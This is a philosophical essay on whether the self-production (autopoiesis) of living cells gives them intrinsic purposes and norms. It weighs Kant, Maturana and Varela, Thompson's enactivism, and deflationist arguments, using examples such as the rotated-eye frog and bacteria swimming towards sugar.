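# Does self-production give living things purposes and norms of their own?

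## The question, and the argument from self-production to purpose

Biologists often describe living things in terms of purposes. They say that a bacterium swims to reach food, or that a cell repairs its membrane to stay alive. Some philosophers think these purposes belong to the organism, while others think the organism is a physical process like any other and the purposes come from whoever is describing it. One branch of this disagreement goes back to the 1970s and centers on the fact that living things continuously produce their own parts.

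The philosophers Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, begin by contrasting how people talk about nonliving and living things. Nobody says that a river moves for purposes of its own, that lightning chooses its path to the ground, or that a candle flame seeks to go on existing or values oxygen because oxygen keeps it alight. Yet many people, including biologists, say that a bacterium seeks sugar and that sugar is good for it. The flame and the bacterium both last only as long as the right substances reach them, and the same physics and chemistry apply to both. Anyone who accepts such talk about bacteria but not about flames therefore needs to explain the difference.

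One such account appeals to self-production. A bacterium builds the machinery that keeps it going, and on this account whatever does that has purposes, and standards of good and bad, of its own. (Whether a flame does anything comparable is itself in dispute.)

### Self-production in the cell

Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, biologists working in Santiago, Chile, introduced the word "autopoiesis", literally self-production, in the early 1970s. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) repeat the definition of an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components, which in turn keep regenerating the network and mark the system off as a distinct unit in the space where it exists.

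The standard example is the living cell. Chemical reactions inside the cell produce the molecules that keep those reactions running, and they also produce the membrane. The membrane holds the molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue, and it would decay if the reactions stopped renewing it. Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, takes three conditions to be necessary and sufficient for the simplest kind of life: a boundary, a network of molecular reactions inside it, and the production and renewal of both by that network.

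The cell's molecules constantly come and go. Maturana and Varela distinguished a system's structure, its actual parts and relations at a given moment, from its organization, the relations that make it the kind of system it is. The organization must stay the same as the material changes, because a cell that loses it is no longer a cell.

Organizational closure is a circular arrangement in which every process of a system depends on other processes in the same system. A closed system can still exchange matter with its surroundings. A cell takes in nutrients and gets rid of waste, and would soon die if it could do neither. It is closed only in the sense that processes inside it produce both its membrane and the things that produce the membrane. The same term also covers a different circle, that of sensing and moving. A bacterium's movements affect what it senses, which in turn affects how it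 moves next. The two circles are easily confused, but much of Villalobos and Ward's argument concerns sensing and moving, while the argument from self-production starts with the circle of production.

Teleology is explanation by purpose. It is extrinsic when the purpose belongs to somebody other than the thing explained. When a brewer keeps yeast to make beer, for example, the purpose is the brewer's. Teleology is intrinsic when the purpose belongs to the thing itself, as it would if a yeast cell took up sugar in order to survive.

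An intrinsic norm is a standard by which things go well or badly for a system, whether or not anyone outside applies it. A brewer's standard for yeast is different because it depends on the brewer's aims. Yeast that ferments until its own alcohol poisons it may satisfy the brewer. If that outcome is still bad for the yeast, and would be bad had no brewer or biologist ever existed, then the yeast has an intrinsic norm.

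Such norms are odd from the standpoint of chemistry. García-Valdecasas (2021) observes in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that no chemical reaction outside life is correct or incorrect, successful or unsuccessful, whereas a living process can fail to achieve an effect that the organism needs. This describes well how biologists talk, but the word "needs" already assumes that the organism has norms of its own. Everyone agrees that a membrane can stop holding a cell together, but they disagree about whether this is a failure in its own right or a change that observers class as a failure because they have survival in mind.

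### Kant's natural purposes

Immanuel Kant described living things as circular in this way in 1790, long before cell biology, in the second half of the *Critique of Judgment*. He largely dismissed explanations in which one natural thing exists for the use of another, such as the claim that rivers exist so that people can travel on them. He was interested in purposiveness within a single thing. In the translation Weber and Varela give, a thing is a natural purpose when it is "both cause and effect of itself". Each part exists through all the others and for the sake of the others and the whole, and the parts produce one another. This mutual production distinguishes organisms from artefacts, whose parts may serve one another but do not produce one another.

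The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs Kant's reasons for thinking that this calls for the notion of purpose. Mechanical causation, as he understood it, runs one way, from the earlier state of a system's parts to the state of the whole. But in an organism the whole also seems to determine the parts. People understand how a whole can do that only in the case of design, where somebody has an idea of the finished object beforehand and makes the parts to fit it. So they think of organisms by analogy with designed things.

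Kant later argues, in *Critique of Judgment §§75-77*, that human minds can make sense of certain natural things only by thinking of a cause that acts on intentions. He holds that nobody is in a position to assert that these things can come about only through such a cause, and he does not conclude that organisms really are products of design or really have purposes. We do not observe purposes in nature, he writes, but "merely add this concept to nature's products in our thought". In his terms the concept is regulative, a rule for conducting inquiry, and not constitutive, a statement of what the object is.

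Kant held that we must judge organisms as if they were purposive, though we cannot know whether they are. This is stronger than the view readers often attribute to him, that talk of purpose is a convenient fiction we can drop once we understand the chemistry. He thought it absurd to hope for a second Newton who would explain even a blade of grass by laws that no intention had ordered. But he also would not rule out that nature contains a hidden mechanical basis for organisms, which a higher understanding than ours might grasp.

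Both sides of the modern dispute can claim part of Kant's view. García-Valdecasas remarks that the early theory of autopoiesis was quite literally Kantian, since Maturana and Varela assigned purposes to the observer's description. Thompson, by contrast, has presented autopoiesis as the naturalistic account of natural purposes that Kant lacked. Thompson's reading faces a difficulty. Kant brought in purpose because he thought mechanism could not explain how parts and whole produce each other. If the theory of autopoiesis now explains this using only molecules and reactions, Kant's reason for speaking of purposes is gone. Someone who still wants to say that the cell has purposes needs a new argument that leads directly from self-production to purpose.

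### The argument in five steps

Stated for the cell, the argument goes as follows.

1. The cell produces itself: its processes make the components that keep those processes going.
2. So the cell is an individual with an identity of its own.
3. So some events help the cell to continue and others threaten its continuation.
4. So some events are good for the cell and others are bad for it.
5. So the cell acts for ends of its own.

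Defenders of the argument divide it into steps differently. Thompson also has five propositions: life is autopoiesis; autopoiesis gives rise to a self; a self brings with it a world of its own; self and world together amount to sense-making, meaning that the organism relates to its surroundings as significant and as attractive or repellent; and sense-making is a minimal form of cognition. He then identifies teleology with sense-making. He thinks the definition of autopoiesis rightly leaves out ends, because purpose arises only when an actual self-producing system interacts with an environment. Weber and Varela go from step 1 to step 5 in one sentence, claiming that self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation".

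Step 1 is descriptive. A biochemist can check it by tracing which reactions produce which molecules, and the result doesn't depend on what anyone thinks is good for cells.

Step 2 is also descriptive if "identity" is meant modestly. A cell makes its own boundary and keeps its organization even as all its material is replaced, so the line between it and its surroundings does not depend on where an observer draws it. A bucketful of seawater, by contrast, is a unit only because somebody filled a bucket. If "identity" means more than this, such as a self with a point of view, step 2 does not follow from step 1 without further argument. Step 2 also does not imply consciousness. Thompson freely applies the word "self" to cells, but he thinks a single cell is unlikely to have subjective experience, which in his view probably requires a nervous system.

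Step 3 sounds evaluative because of its verbs. It is easy to restate without them: the network of reactions continues for longer when sugar is present and stops when a detergent dissolves the membrane. These are facts about causes and effects, and facts of this kind are very common. Oxygen prolongs a candle flame and carbon dioxide does not, but as Villalobos and Ward's example shows, few people are tempted to conclude that oxygen is good from the flame's point of view.

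Step 4 introduces evaluation. "Sugar prolongs the cell" describes an effect, whereas "sugar is good for the cell" means that the effect counts in favour of something. One way to justify this step is to define "good for a system" as "tends to prolong it". Step 4 is then true by definition, but oxygen is good for flames in the same sense, so the contrast between flame and bacterium is lost. Another way, closer to what enactivists intend, is to say that the cell sets the standard itself, because its activity achieves the cell's own continuation. But "achieves" can mean either that the activity results in continuation, which is true and descriptive, or that the activity aims at it, which the argument has to establish. A different route, which Weber and Varela take from the philosopher Hans Jonas, starts with our own experience of being alive and draws its support from that experience rather than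 from the biochemistry of self-production.

Step 5 moves from goods to purposes. Suppose a current carries a cell into a patch of sugar. The sugar helps the cell survive longer and, if step 4 is right, is good for it. But the cell has not acted for the sake of anything. Step 5 therefore needs some account of how the good of an outcome bears on what the cell does.

The last two steps can also be reversed, so that the cell aims at its own continuation and whatever serves this aim is good for it. Weber and Varela's text reads more naturally this way, since they begin with a basic purpose of maintaining identity and derive the value of things in the environment from it. This order makes value easy to derive, but the argument then depends entirely on the basic purpose, which can't itself be derived from value without circularity.

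### Useful, true, and made true by what?

Some of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions as one: whether it is useful to describe living things as having purposes, whether such descriptions are true, and whether self-production makes them true.

There is little disagreement that describing organisms as having purposes is useful. A biologist who designs an experiment by asking what a bacterium is trying to do will often learn something. Villalobos and Ward accept that observers can describe organisms as directed towards things, provided nobody treats this directedness as a property of the organism's own sensing and moving. Kant went further and thought such descriptions were indispensable.

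Describing organisms as having purposes can be useful even if they don't really have them. Many biologists use the term "teleonomy" for apparent goal-directedness, which doesn't imply real goals. On this view, natural selection has left organisms with features that look purposive, and talk of purpose is shorthand for a causal history. Kant left open, on principle, whether organisms really have purposes. Enactivists hold that the descriptions are literally true, and that a bacterium would have its purposes even if nobody described it.

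García-Valdecasas agrees with enactivists that purposes are real causes in nature, but he denies that autopoiesis accounts for them, because he thinks some non-living processes already fit its definition. His example is autocatalysis, in which the product of a chemical reaction speeds up that same reaction. He argues that such processes lack a beneficiary, an individual for whose good the work takes place. He favours the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's theory of "teleodynamics", which requires several self-organizing processes linked so that each checks the others' tendency to use up the conditions they depend on.

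If one of the five steps fails, the argument does not show that self-production gives living things purposes, but bacteria may still have purposes. Villalobos and Ward say that there may be other grounds for the enactivist attitude to life, and that their own preferred theory may be mistaken.

Enactivists, chiefly Evan Thompson, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Varela in his last years, hold that the self-maintaining organization of living things gives them purposes and norms of their own. Deflationists hold that self-production is a mechanism like any other and that observers read the purposes into it. The main deflationists are Maturana, Villalobos, Ward and the younger Varela, who wrote with Maturana in 1972 that living systems are purposeless machines. "Enactivist" is also used for theories that explain perception through bodily action and make no claim about self-production, but those theories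 are not at issue here.

Enactivists and deflationists agree on most of the biology, including that cells produce themselves and that sensing and moving form a loop. They start from different assumptions. Villalobos and Ward describe the deflationist attitude as treating life like any other natural phenomenon, and they include among its assumptions that natural phenomena have no goals and are subject to no norms. They describe the enactivist attitude as starting from our own experience of having goals and asking why other living things should lack them. Neither starting point is a biological finding, so an enactivist can fairly object that the deflationist has assumed there are no purposes in nature, and a deflationist can reply that the enactivist has assumed that what is true of humans is true of cells.

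## The cell as a machine without purposes

The deflationist case begins with an essay that Maturana and Varela published in Chile in 1972. An English version, "Autopoiesis: The Organization of the Living", appeared in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980). In it, they set out to explain living things using only forces and principles found in the rest of the physical universe. By the end of the second chapter, they conclude that living systems are "purposeless systems".

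Maturana and Varela argued against biologists who agreed that organisms consist only of molecules but thought purpose was essential to what a living thing is. They saw no need to argue with the few biologists who still believed in vital forces.

### Machines, cars and crystals

Maturana and Varela define a machine by its organization alone, whereas people usually identify one by its parts and by what it is for. On their definition, a machine can be made of any materials that can enter into the right relations. When they call a bacterium a machine, they mean that a biologist can explain it by describing how its processes depend on one another, much as an engineer explains a control system. They are not implying that somebody designed it.

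Artificial machines have aims, even if only to amuse, but those aims come from people. Mentioning a machine's aim helps a listener picture it quickly. Someone who has never seen a corkscrew can roughly work out its shape after hearing that it pulls corks from bottles. But the screw would grip a cork in the same way if nobody knew its purpose, so Maturana and Varela do not count the aim as part of the machine's organization.

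Some machines keep one of their variables constant or within narrow limits. An autopoietic machine is one of these, and the variable it keeps constant is its own organization. Its components keep regenerating the network that produces them and mark that network off as a unit.

A car does not fit this definition, because none of the processes in a running car produces its pistons or tyres. A crystal does not fit either, because the positions of its parts make it a unit, and those positions can stay the same while nothing happens. An autopoietic machine is defined by relations of production, which exist only while production is going on. A cell that has just died may look much as it did a minute earlier, but it is no longer an autopoietic machine because its processes have stopped.

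Maturana and Varela show how a living cell meets the definition by describing what its molecules contribute. Proteins, lipids, carbohydrates and nucleic acids form the membrane and the other structures that keep reacting molecules close together. DNA and RNA help determine which proteins the cell makes, and the match between an enzyme and the molecules it acts on determines which reactions take place. Their speed depends largely on metabolites, the small molecules the cell makes and uses.

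These contributions form a circle. DNA takes part in making proteins. Proteins, as enzymes and building material, take part in making more proteins, as well as nucleic acids, lipids and metabolites. The metabolites affect the speed of all these reactions, which can occur only within structures that the same reactions built.

This description contains no account of what any molecule is for. Maturana and Varela exclude purposes so strictly that they reject the familiar statement that DNA codes for proteins. They argue that coding is a notion from human design, and that the cell contains only molecules reacting with other molecules.

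### Monod's project

The colleague they name is Jacques Monod, the French molecular biologist, whose *Le hasard et la nécessité* had appeared in 1970. Merlin (2015), in *Monod's conception of chance*, lists three properties by which Monod distinguished living things from everything else. They build themselves, with almost no shaping from outside. They reproduce their complex structure without variation from one generation to the next. And they have a project, which is to transmit their species' invariant content. Monod called this third property teleonomy, and he held that all of an organism's structures and activities contribute to the project. Teleonomy usually means only apparent goal-directedness, but Monod's definition also specifies what the organism's activities are for.

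Maturana and Varela object that Monod subordinates the individual organism to a plan that the species defines, and does not explain what makes the individual a living unit. A species has nothing to transmit until there are living individuals. One could add that a mule is plainly alive, although it is usually sterile and so has almost no prospect of transmitting anything.

This is a good objection to using teleonomy to define life. But it does not show that organisms lack purposes, because a thing can have properties that do not define it. All mammals have weight, for example, though weight does not make them mammals. Maturana and Varela need a further argument to show that organisms have no purposes.

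### Two states in one observer's mind

Maturana and Varela's (1980) stated aim in the chapter *Dispensability of Teleonomy* is only to show that notions of purpose are unnecessary for understanding how living things are organized.

They start by describing an organization as relations between components and rules for how the components interact and change. Given the machine's current state and the conditions around it, these rules determine its next state. Suppose a small tear opens in a cell's membrane. Water drives the oily tails of the lipid molecules together, and the gap closes. The fact that the cell would otherwise have died has no effect on any of the molecules.

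An observer can also say that the cell closed its membrane in order to survive. Maturana and Varela argue that to say this, the observer has to think of two states at once, the torn membrane and the surviving cell, and explain one by referring to the other. The cell itself only passes from one state to the next. The connection that "in order to" expresses therefore belongs to what they call the domain of description, which includes whatever is part of an observer's account of a system but not of its operation. This domain exists because an observer can look at a system and its surroundings together and relate the two.

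They treat function in the same way. In his introduction to the English edition, Maturana imagines a component A that interacts with B. This leads B to interact with C, which reduces the production of D. A interacts only with B, but an observer who sees the whole chain may say that A controls the production of D. The word "controls" relates A to the state of the whole system, and Maturana holds that only an observer can make this connection.

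Maturana and Varela treat development similarly. They hold that an embryo is a complete living unit at every stage, though it looks unfinished to somebody who knows what the adult will be like.

They conclude that purpose and function explain nothing about how a system operates, although mentioning them can direct a listener's attention. They add that an observer can, given a suitable context, ascribe a purpose to any process with a predictable course, for instance by saying that a river is making for the sea. This is a more serious challenge than the point about two states, because anyone who thinks that cells have purposes and rivers do not must explain the difference.

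### The frog with a rotated eye

Maturana and Varela apply the same reasoning to behaviour. They claim that an autopoietic machine has no inputs or outputs. Outside events can disturb it and set off changes, but how it changes depends on how it is built. Maturana later called this structural determinism and, Villalobos and Ward report, illustrated it with push-button machines. Pressing the button starts a tape recorder, but the recorder plays music because of how it is built.

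Maturana held that every physical system, living or not, is structurally determined. Villalobos and Ward conclude that self-determination in this sense cannot set organisms apart from other things. It also cannot settle whether a system has purposes, because a system whose surroundings never determine what it does may or may not have ends of its own.

Maturana and Varela's *The Tree of Knowledge* (Russian edition, 2001) describes an experiment, citing work that the neurobiologist Roger Sperry published in 1945. An experimenter cuts around the edge of a tadpole's eye without damaging the optic nerve, rotates the eye 180 degrees, and lets the animal grow into a frog. When the experimenter covers the rotated eye and presents a worm, the frog's tongue hits the worm. When the experimenter covers the normal eye instead, the tongue misses by 180 degrees. If the worm is in front of the frog and below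 it, the frog strikes upwards and backwards. The frog repeats this mistake however many times the experimenter tries.

Maturana and Varela argue that up, down, front and back in the outside world exist for the experimenter and not for the frog. Inside the frog there is only a correlation between the place where something disturbs the retina and the muscles that move the tongue, mouth and neck. The operation leaves that correlation intact. On this reading, when the frog appears to aim at the worm and get the direction wrong, the error exists for the experimenter, who can see both the worm and the tongue. Maturana and Varela write that descriptions in terms of goals help observers communicate with one another but are inadequate as scientific explanations.

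The experiment is good evidence that the direction of the strike depends on which part of the retina the worm's image reaches, and that missing does not correct the next strike. It is weaker evidence that the error exists only for an observer. A frog with both eyes rotated would probably starve if it had to catch its own food, whether or not anybody was watching. Deflationists and enactivists can agree on this and still disagree about whether starving counts as failure by a standard of the frog's own.

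The frog also suits the deflationists because it never learns. An animal that corrected its aim after a few misses would look much more goal-directed. Maturana and Varela could still say that the misses had triggered changes in its nervous system, which an observer had classed as corrections. Since their view of purpose is compatible with either outcome, the experiment illustrates it more than it tests it.

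They also compare living things to a man who has spent his whole life inside a submarine. People on the shore congratulate him by radio on avoiding the reefs and surfacing gracefully. He doesn't know what they mean, because he has only moved levers and maintained certain relations between dial readings. The comparison helps show how a system can cope with its surroundings without representing them. But the man's ignorance of reefs does not show that hitting one would be bad only from the point of view of people on the shore, since a reef could sink the submarine even if nobody there knew about it.

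### Purposes that are not extra causes

If Maturana and Varela are right that a cell's present state and its surroundings account for whatever it does next, then a purpose is not an additional cause, and biologists can explain the cell's behavior without it. The cell could still have purposes. A gas has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it, even though the temperature is not an additional cause alongside the collisions between its molecules.

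Somebody who could track every molecule in a cell could in principle predict its later states without using the concept of autopoiesis, or self-production, either. Maturana and Varela do not conclude that self-production exists only in descriptions, and in his introduction Maturana denies that what a whole does can be reduced to what its components do. So they cannot dismiss purpose merely because molecular predictions do not require it.

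They have a better reason for treating self-production and purpose differently. Self-production consists of relations among processes that are going on now, whereas a purpose seems to connect a present process with a future outcome that may never happen. This is an objection to the view that the future outcome acts on the present, but not to the enactivist view that for a cell to have a purpose is just for it to have its present circular organization. Enactivists still have to explain why that organization amounts to a purpose, but the chapter gives no argument that it could not.

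The argument has another gap. Maturana and Varela infer that whatever is not part of a system's organization belongs to an observer's description, but some facts belong to neither. For example, a cell's descent from another cell is not a relation among its present components, but it is a fact whether or not anyone describes the cell. If an organism's purposes depended on its evolutionary history, they might be facts of this kind.

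Maturana's introduction makes it harder still to single out purpose. He regrets having spoken of causal relations in an earlier essay because, he says, causality too belongs to the domain of descriptions. If so, being in that domain does not by itself make purpose less real than causation. To distinguish the two, he could say that components interact with their neighbours, while talk of purpose adds a reference to the whole. He would then need to explain why a fact about the whole must come from the observer.

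### "Subordinate" and "independent"

Two claims in the 1972 essay seem to conflict with its conclusion. Maturana and Varela write that autopoietic machines "subordinate all changes to the maintenance of their own organization". They also write that these machines actively maintain an identity that does not depend on their interactions with an observer. In ordinary English, the first claim describes means to an end, and the second implies that the end is the system's own.

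They can restate the first claim without mentioning a purpose. If a cell undergoes a change that its organization cannot survive, it stops being a living cell. So every change in a cell that is still alive has been compatible with its organization. Their chapter on teleonomy supports this reading, because they explain there that a living system would disintegrate if its changes were not subordinated to its organization. They also admit that anything disintegrates when it loses the organization that defines it.

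That admission makes the restated claim rather weak. An intact crystal has also undergone only changes compatible with its being a crystal, but Maturana and Varela do not call crystals autonomous. To set cells apart, they have to add that a cell compensates for disturbances by producing components. This is a real difference, and a biochemist can describe it without mentioning purposes. A deflationist can therefore keep the word "subordinate" as long as it means no more than this.

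They also describe changes in other machines, such as cars, as subordinate to the production of something other than the machine itself, which gives enactivists an argument. A running car produces motion, heat, noise and exhaust fumes, and motion counts as its product only because people want to travel. Nobody has to choose a cell's product in this way. A cell renews its parts and also gives off heat and waste, but its processes would soon stop without the renewed parts, while most of the waste could vanish without harming those processes. An enactivist can say that the cell's organization itself marks out one of its effects as its end. A deflationist can accept that the cell's processes depend on the renewed parts but deny that this makes those parts an end.

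The claim about identity commits Maturana and Varela to much of the argument from self-production. If a cell is an individual regardless of who observes it, the conditions under which it continues or ceases to exist do not depend on an observer either. They can accept this and still deny that continuing to exist is good for the cell. Varela later came to think that self-production does bring purposes with it, but he and Maturana did not claim this in 1972.

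By 1980 Maturana was less willing to treat identity as independent of observers. In the introduction he writes that a unit's identity depends on the operation that distinguishes it from its background. If only observers could perform this operation, self-production would not show that the cell is an individual in its own right. The cell would be a unit only because somebody had picked it out, just like a bucketful of seawater. But Maturana says that something other than an observer can also perform the operation, and a cell that builds its own membrane seems a good candidate.

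### Maturana's later position and strict naturalism

Froese and Stewart (2010), in *Life After Ashby*, describe a growing consensus that the original concept of autopoiesis is necessary but not sufficient for telling the living from the non-living, partly because it does not meet certain normative requirements. They add that it does not deal adequately with experience, which enactivists want a theory of life to cover. Maturana replied in 2011. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, place this reply in a series of papers, beginning about a decade earlier, in which he clarified his own view and his relations with Varela.

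The complaint that autopoiesis supplies no norms has force only if living things have norms to explain. Maturana and Varela left norms out in 1972 because they thought that goals and functions came from observers. Someone who still holds that view can accept that the theory supplies no norms and deny that this is a defect.

By 2003 Maturana had gone further. Villalobos and Ward quote an essay from that year in which he writes that "the environment exists only for an observer" and that a living system operating as a closed system has no inside or outside. They take him to be talking about the circle of sensing and moving, which runs out through the surroundings and back, and they do not deny that organisms have physical boundaries. His later claims therefore bear on whether behaviour is directed at the world, and do not retract the claim that a cell makes its own membrane.

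Villalobos and Ward use the name "strict naturalism" for the deflationist starting point that nothing in nature has goals or is subject to norms. This is a much stronger commitment than the one Maturana and Varela announced at the start of their essay, which was to appeal only to physical forces. Their commitment rules out a vital spirit, but it leaves open whether some physical systems have purposes.

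Defenders of strict naturalism treat it as a method. They describe organisms without appealing to purposes or norms, and would revise the method if the natural sciences showed that these are natural properties of organisms. This is a reasonable way to conduct research, though it supports a more cautious conclusion than the one Maturana and Varela drew. A biologist who has found no evidence of purposes in a cell has reason not to claim that it has any, but that is not enough to conclude that it has none.

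It is also hard to say what would count as a demonstration. Any new discovery about a cell will presumably concern its components and their interactions, and a deflationist could use the 1972 argument to attribute any apparent purpose to the observer. If strict naturalism is to be open to revision in practice, its defenders have to say what sort of finding would lead them to abandon that argument.

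## The bacterium that swims towards sugar

In 1972 Maturana and Varela concluded that living systems have no purposes. Varela later argued against this conclusion in *Life after Kant*, a paper he wrote with Andreas Weber that appeared in 2002, the year after Varela died. Weber and Varela keep the 1972 description of the cell more or less as it was, but they hold that organisms are subjects with purposes and values.

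### From an identity to a standpoint

Weber and Varela start from the cell's individuality. A cell that produces itself cannot seal itself off from its surroundings, so what happens there affects whether it continues to exist. They conclude that the cell has a standpoint from which some things are attractive and others repellent.

Weber and Varela say the cell's basic purpose is to maintain its own identity, and from this they derive a second purpose, to give its surroundings meaning. To explain the second purpose, they distinguish the cell's environment, the physical impacts it receives, from its world, the environment as it matters to something that is maintaining itself. The world is much smaller than the environment. A radio signal passing through a pond is part of the environment of the bacteria there, but it isn't part of their world because it makes no difference to their self-production.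 Weber and Varela say that whatever does make a difference always has value for the cell.

A biochemist may object that the chemistry can be fully described without giving the cell a point of view. Weber and Varela agree that one can describe the circle of metabolism and membrane entirely from outside, and remark that most biochemists do. But they deny that this rules out a point of view that comes with the cell's self-construction. They propose no new laws for the particles in organisms and no extra force that shapes living matter, so they are not bringing back the vital forces that the 1972 essay excluded. This makes their position hard to refute with biochemical findings, but also impossible to establish with them. For further support they turn to Jonas's appeal to the experience of being alive.

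A bacterium has a standpoint in the sense that it is in one place and responds to some chemicals and not to others, but a smoke alarm has a standpoint in that sense too. Weber and Varela need a standpoint from which things matter, and the cell's individuality does not provide one on its own. Enactivists use the example of a bacterium feeding to argue that the cell does have one.

### Sucrose and food

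Many bacteria are rod-shaped and swim by rotating threads called flagella. *Living Ways of Sense Making* (Thompson 2011) describes how they steer. When the flagella turn in coordination, they form a propeller that moves the cell forward; otherwise the cell tumbles at random. As it moves, the cell detects whether the sugar level is rising or falling. It keeps going if the level is rising, but if the level is falling, it tumbles until it happens to face a direction in which the level rises again.

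The cell only has to respond to the difference between the sugar level now and the level a moment ago. By repeating these two movements, it can travel a long way to a richer spot without needing to detect where the sugar is. Bacteria of this kind can detect about fifty chemicals. They swim towards sugars and amino acids and away from acids and heavy metals.

Varela remarked in 1991 that sucrose is significant as food only when a bacterium swims towards higher concentrations of it and metabolizes it. Thompson (2005) develops this remark in *Sensorimotor subjectivity*, arguing that sucrose would have the same molecular structure in a world without life, but is food only in relation to an organism whose metabolism can use it. Thompson concludes that the bacterium's surroundings have a "surplus of significance" compared with their physics and chemistry because the cell is a self-producing system.

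Thompson points out that sucrose could not be food unless its molecules could form a gradient and get through a membrane, so the cell does not invent its food. He already had this concern in the late 1980s, when he and Varela were writing *The Embodied Mind*. Varela would write that an organism enacts its world, which to Thompson suggested that organisms construct the world they live in, so he kept rewriting such sentences to say that the interaction between organism and environment brings forth a world.

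Thompson's claim that bacteria have a perspective does not imply that they feel anything. In a later paper, *Could all life be sentient*, he distinguishes responding to a stimulus from feeling. By 2011 he had also stopped treating all sense-making as cognition. He now says that a single cell makes sense of its surroundings but is not cognitive, if cognition means being directed at objects as such.

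The example shows that being food is a relation between a substance and an organism, but it is less clear that the relation involves a norm. Water corrodes iron but not gold, so whether water is corrosive depends on what it touches. Yet nobody concludes that iron has a standard of its own by which rusting is bad. "Food" sounds different from "corrosive" because people usually apply it to things that are good to eat. If it means only "a substance that this organism's metabolism can use", then sucrose is food for a bacterium in the same way that water is corrosive to iron.

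Thompson tries to rule out this reading. He says that sucrose's status as a nutrient depends on more than how it bonds with molecules in the cell membrane, and belongs to the cell as an individual that behaves as a unit. Sucrose that enters a cell does help to rebuild the network that takes sucrose in, and nothing like this happens when iron rusts. But a substance's effect on a whole can be just as purely causal as its effect on a part. An enactivist still needs to explain why what helps the cell to continue is good for it.

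A bacterium's swimming might be a reason to think it has purposes of its own. It swims to where there is more sucrose instead of just absorbing whatever reaches it, and this looks like an activity with an aim.

### The circle argument

Villalobos and Ward deny that the loop of sensing and moving gives an organism any such aim. Their argument has two premises, from which they draw two conclusions:

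1. What an organism senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses, so its sensing and moving form a closed loop that runs through its surroundings.
2. A closed loop has no beginning, no end, and no part that the rest of it points towards.
3. So the loop gives no reason to say that the organism is directed at its surroundings and not at some other part of the loop.
4. So if an organism is directed at its surroundings, something other than the loop must make it so.

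Both sides accept the first premise. Thompson himself quotes the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who observed that an animal moves in response to stimulation, but receives that stimulation only because its earlier movements exposed its sense organs to it. Nobody can say which came first. Maturana wrote in 1975 that the environment is only an intervening element through which an organism's motor surfaces act on its sensory surfaces. On this description, the water around a bacterium plays the same role as the proteins inside it, since each passes an effect to the next stage of the loop.

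Villalobos and Ward support the second premise by comparing an arrow with a circle. An arrow has a beginning, an end and a direction, but a circle has none of these. An observer can treat stimulation as the start of an organism's loop and movement as the end, perhaps with good reason, but could just as well do the opposite. Villalobos and Ward also explain why organisms still seem directed at their surroundings. A biologist watching a bacterium is outside it, in the part of the loop between the flagella and the receptors, and so naturally takes that part to be what the bacterium's activity is directed at.

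Maturana claims that a closed system has no inside or outside for itself, because it has no way to distinguish the two. Suppose an experimenter holds a bacterium still and pumps steadily sweeter water past it. Its receptors change as they would if it were swimming up a sugar gradient, so their changes don't show whether the cell or the water is moving.

Villalobos and Ward compare the direction of the loop to whether a moving object is approaching or moving away, which depends on a point of reference and not only on the object's own properties. This is true, but it does not show that approaching depends on an observer. A comet can approach the Earth before anyone has seen it, because the Earth is the point of reference. The comparison shows that something besides the loop has to determine its direction, but that could be the cell. However, a comet approaching the Earth is not aiming at it,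 so a direction that no observer has chosen may still not be a purpose.

The second premise needs more defence than it gets. Merleau-Ponty and Thompson agree that the loop has no start or end. Villalobos and Ward go further and call it symmetric, with all its portions equivalent, but a loop can lack a start and end without being symmetric. If a current carries a bacterium a little way down a sugar gradient, its swimming and tumbling tend to take it back up, whereas if somebody moves the sugar a little way off, nothing in the sugar tends to take it back to the bacterium. The two parts of the loop behave differently, and this difference does not depend on an observer.

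Thompson relies on a similar difference in a reply to the philosopher Donn Welton. Welton had argued that sucrose controls the bacterium from outside by drawing it up the gradient, and that this makes sucrose attractive. Thompson agrees that organism and environment influence each other, but he says that a living thing can adjust how they interact, as a bird does when it glides on the wind, while the environment typically does not. He thinks nobody could explain the directedness of living things without this asymmetry. However, the asymmetry itself shows only that the bacterium corrects its course while the sugar does not, and Thompson assumes the purposes in question when he describes organisms as adjusting events "to their own ends".

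Machines correct their course too. In 2005 Thompson discussed a missile guidance system that tracks an aircraft. He denied that such a system has a point of view or any mastery of what it does, because it does not produce and maintain itself, and said that observers merely attribute the mastery to it. So he cannot think that a loop of sensing and moving is enough to make a bacterium directed at sugar. He already accepts the circle argument's conclusion about single cells. The argument is more damaging to what he says about animals in *Mind in Life* (2007). In passages that Villalobos and Ward quote, he says that the closure of sensing and moving produces a "sensorimotor self" and a world for that self.

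There is another reason to doubt that the loop can make a bacterium directed at its food. Suppose a molecule fits a bacterium's sugar receptor, but the cell's enzymes cannot break it down. The bacterium would swim towards this molecule just as it swims towards sugar. Judging by its steering alone, we could equally say that it seeks food or that it seeks occupied receptors. Anyone who thinks it is really after sugar has to appeal to something else, most obviously the cell's metabolism.

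### What the cell makes and what it does not

The water around a bacterium is part of its loop of sensing and moving but not of its circle of production, because the cell makes its enzymes, flagella and membrane but not the water or the sugar in it. Moreno and Barandiaran, in *A Naturalized Account of the Inside-Outside Dichotomy*, use this difference to argue that cells have an inside and an outside that no observer has chosen. Villalobos and Ward list the paper among those their criticism covers, although the paper's argument starts from production.

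Moreno and Barandiaran distinguish constructive processes, which build the cell and its membrane, from interactive processes, the exchanges with its surroundings that the cell needs and partly controls. One of their examples is active transport, in which a cell uses energy to move substances across its membrane. Reactions inside the cell supply the energy and build the molecules that do the transporting.

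Constructive and interactive processes depend on each other, but Moreno and Barandiaran argue that the constructive ones are more fundamental. If an exchange with the surroundings breaks off, the cell's inner organization can start another. A bacterium that loses one sugar gradient can tumble and swim until it finds a new one, but swimming cannot rebuild a cell whose metabolism has stopped. They conclude that the inside comes first and that the outside exists only in relation to it. To create an inside of this kind, the membrane has to let some substances through and keep others in, and the cell has to make the membrane itself, since otherwise the cell could not adjust it. By this test, a candle flame has no true inside, even though it helps to keep itself burning.

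This is a good answer to anyone who takes Maturana to mean that a cell has no boundary until an observer draws one. "Making a distinction" can mean recognising a difference or producing one. A bacterium may be unable to recognise the difference between itself and the water, but it produces that difference whenever it adds material to its membrane.

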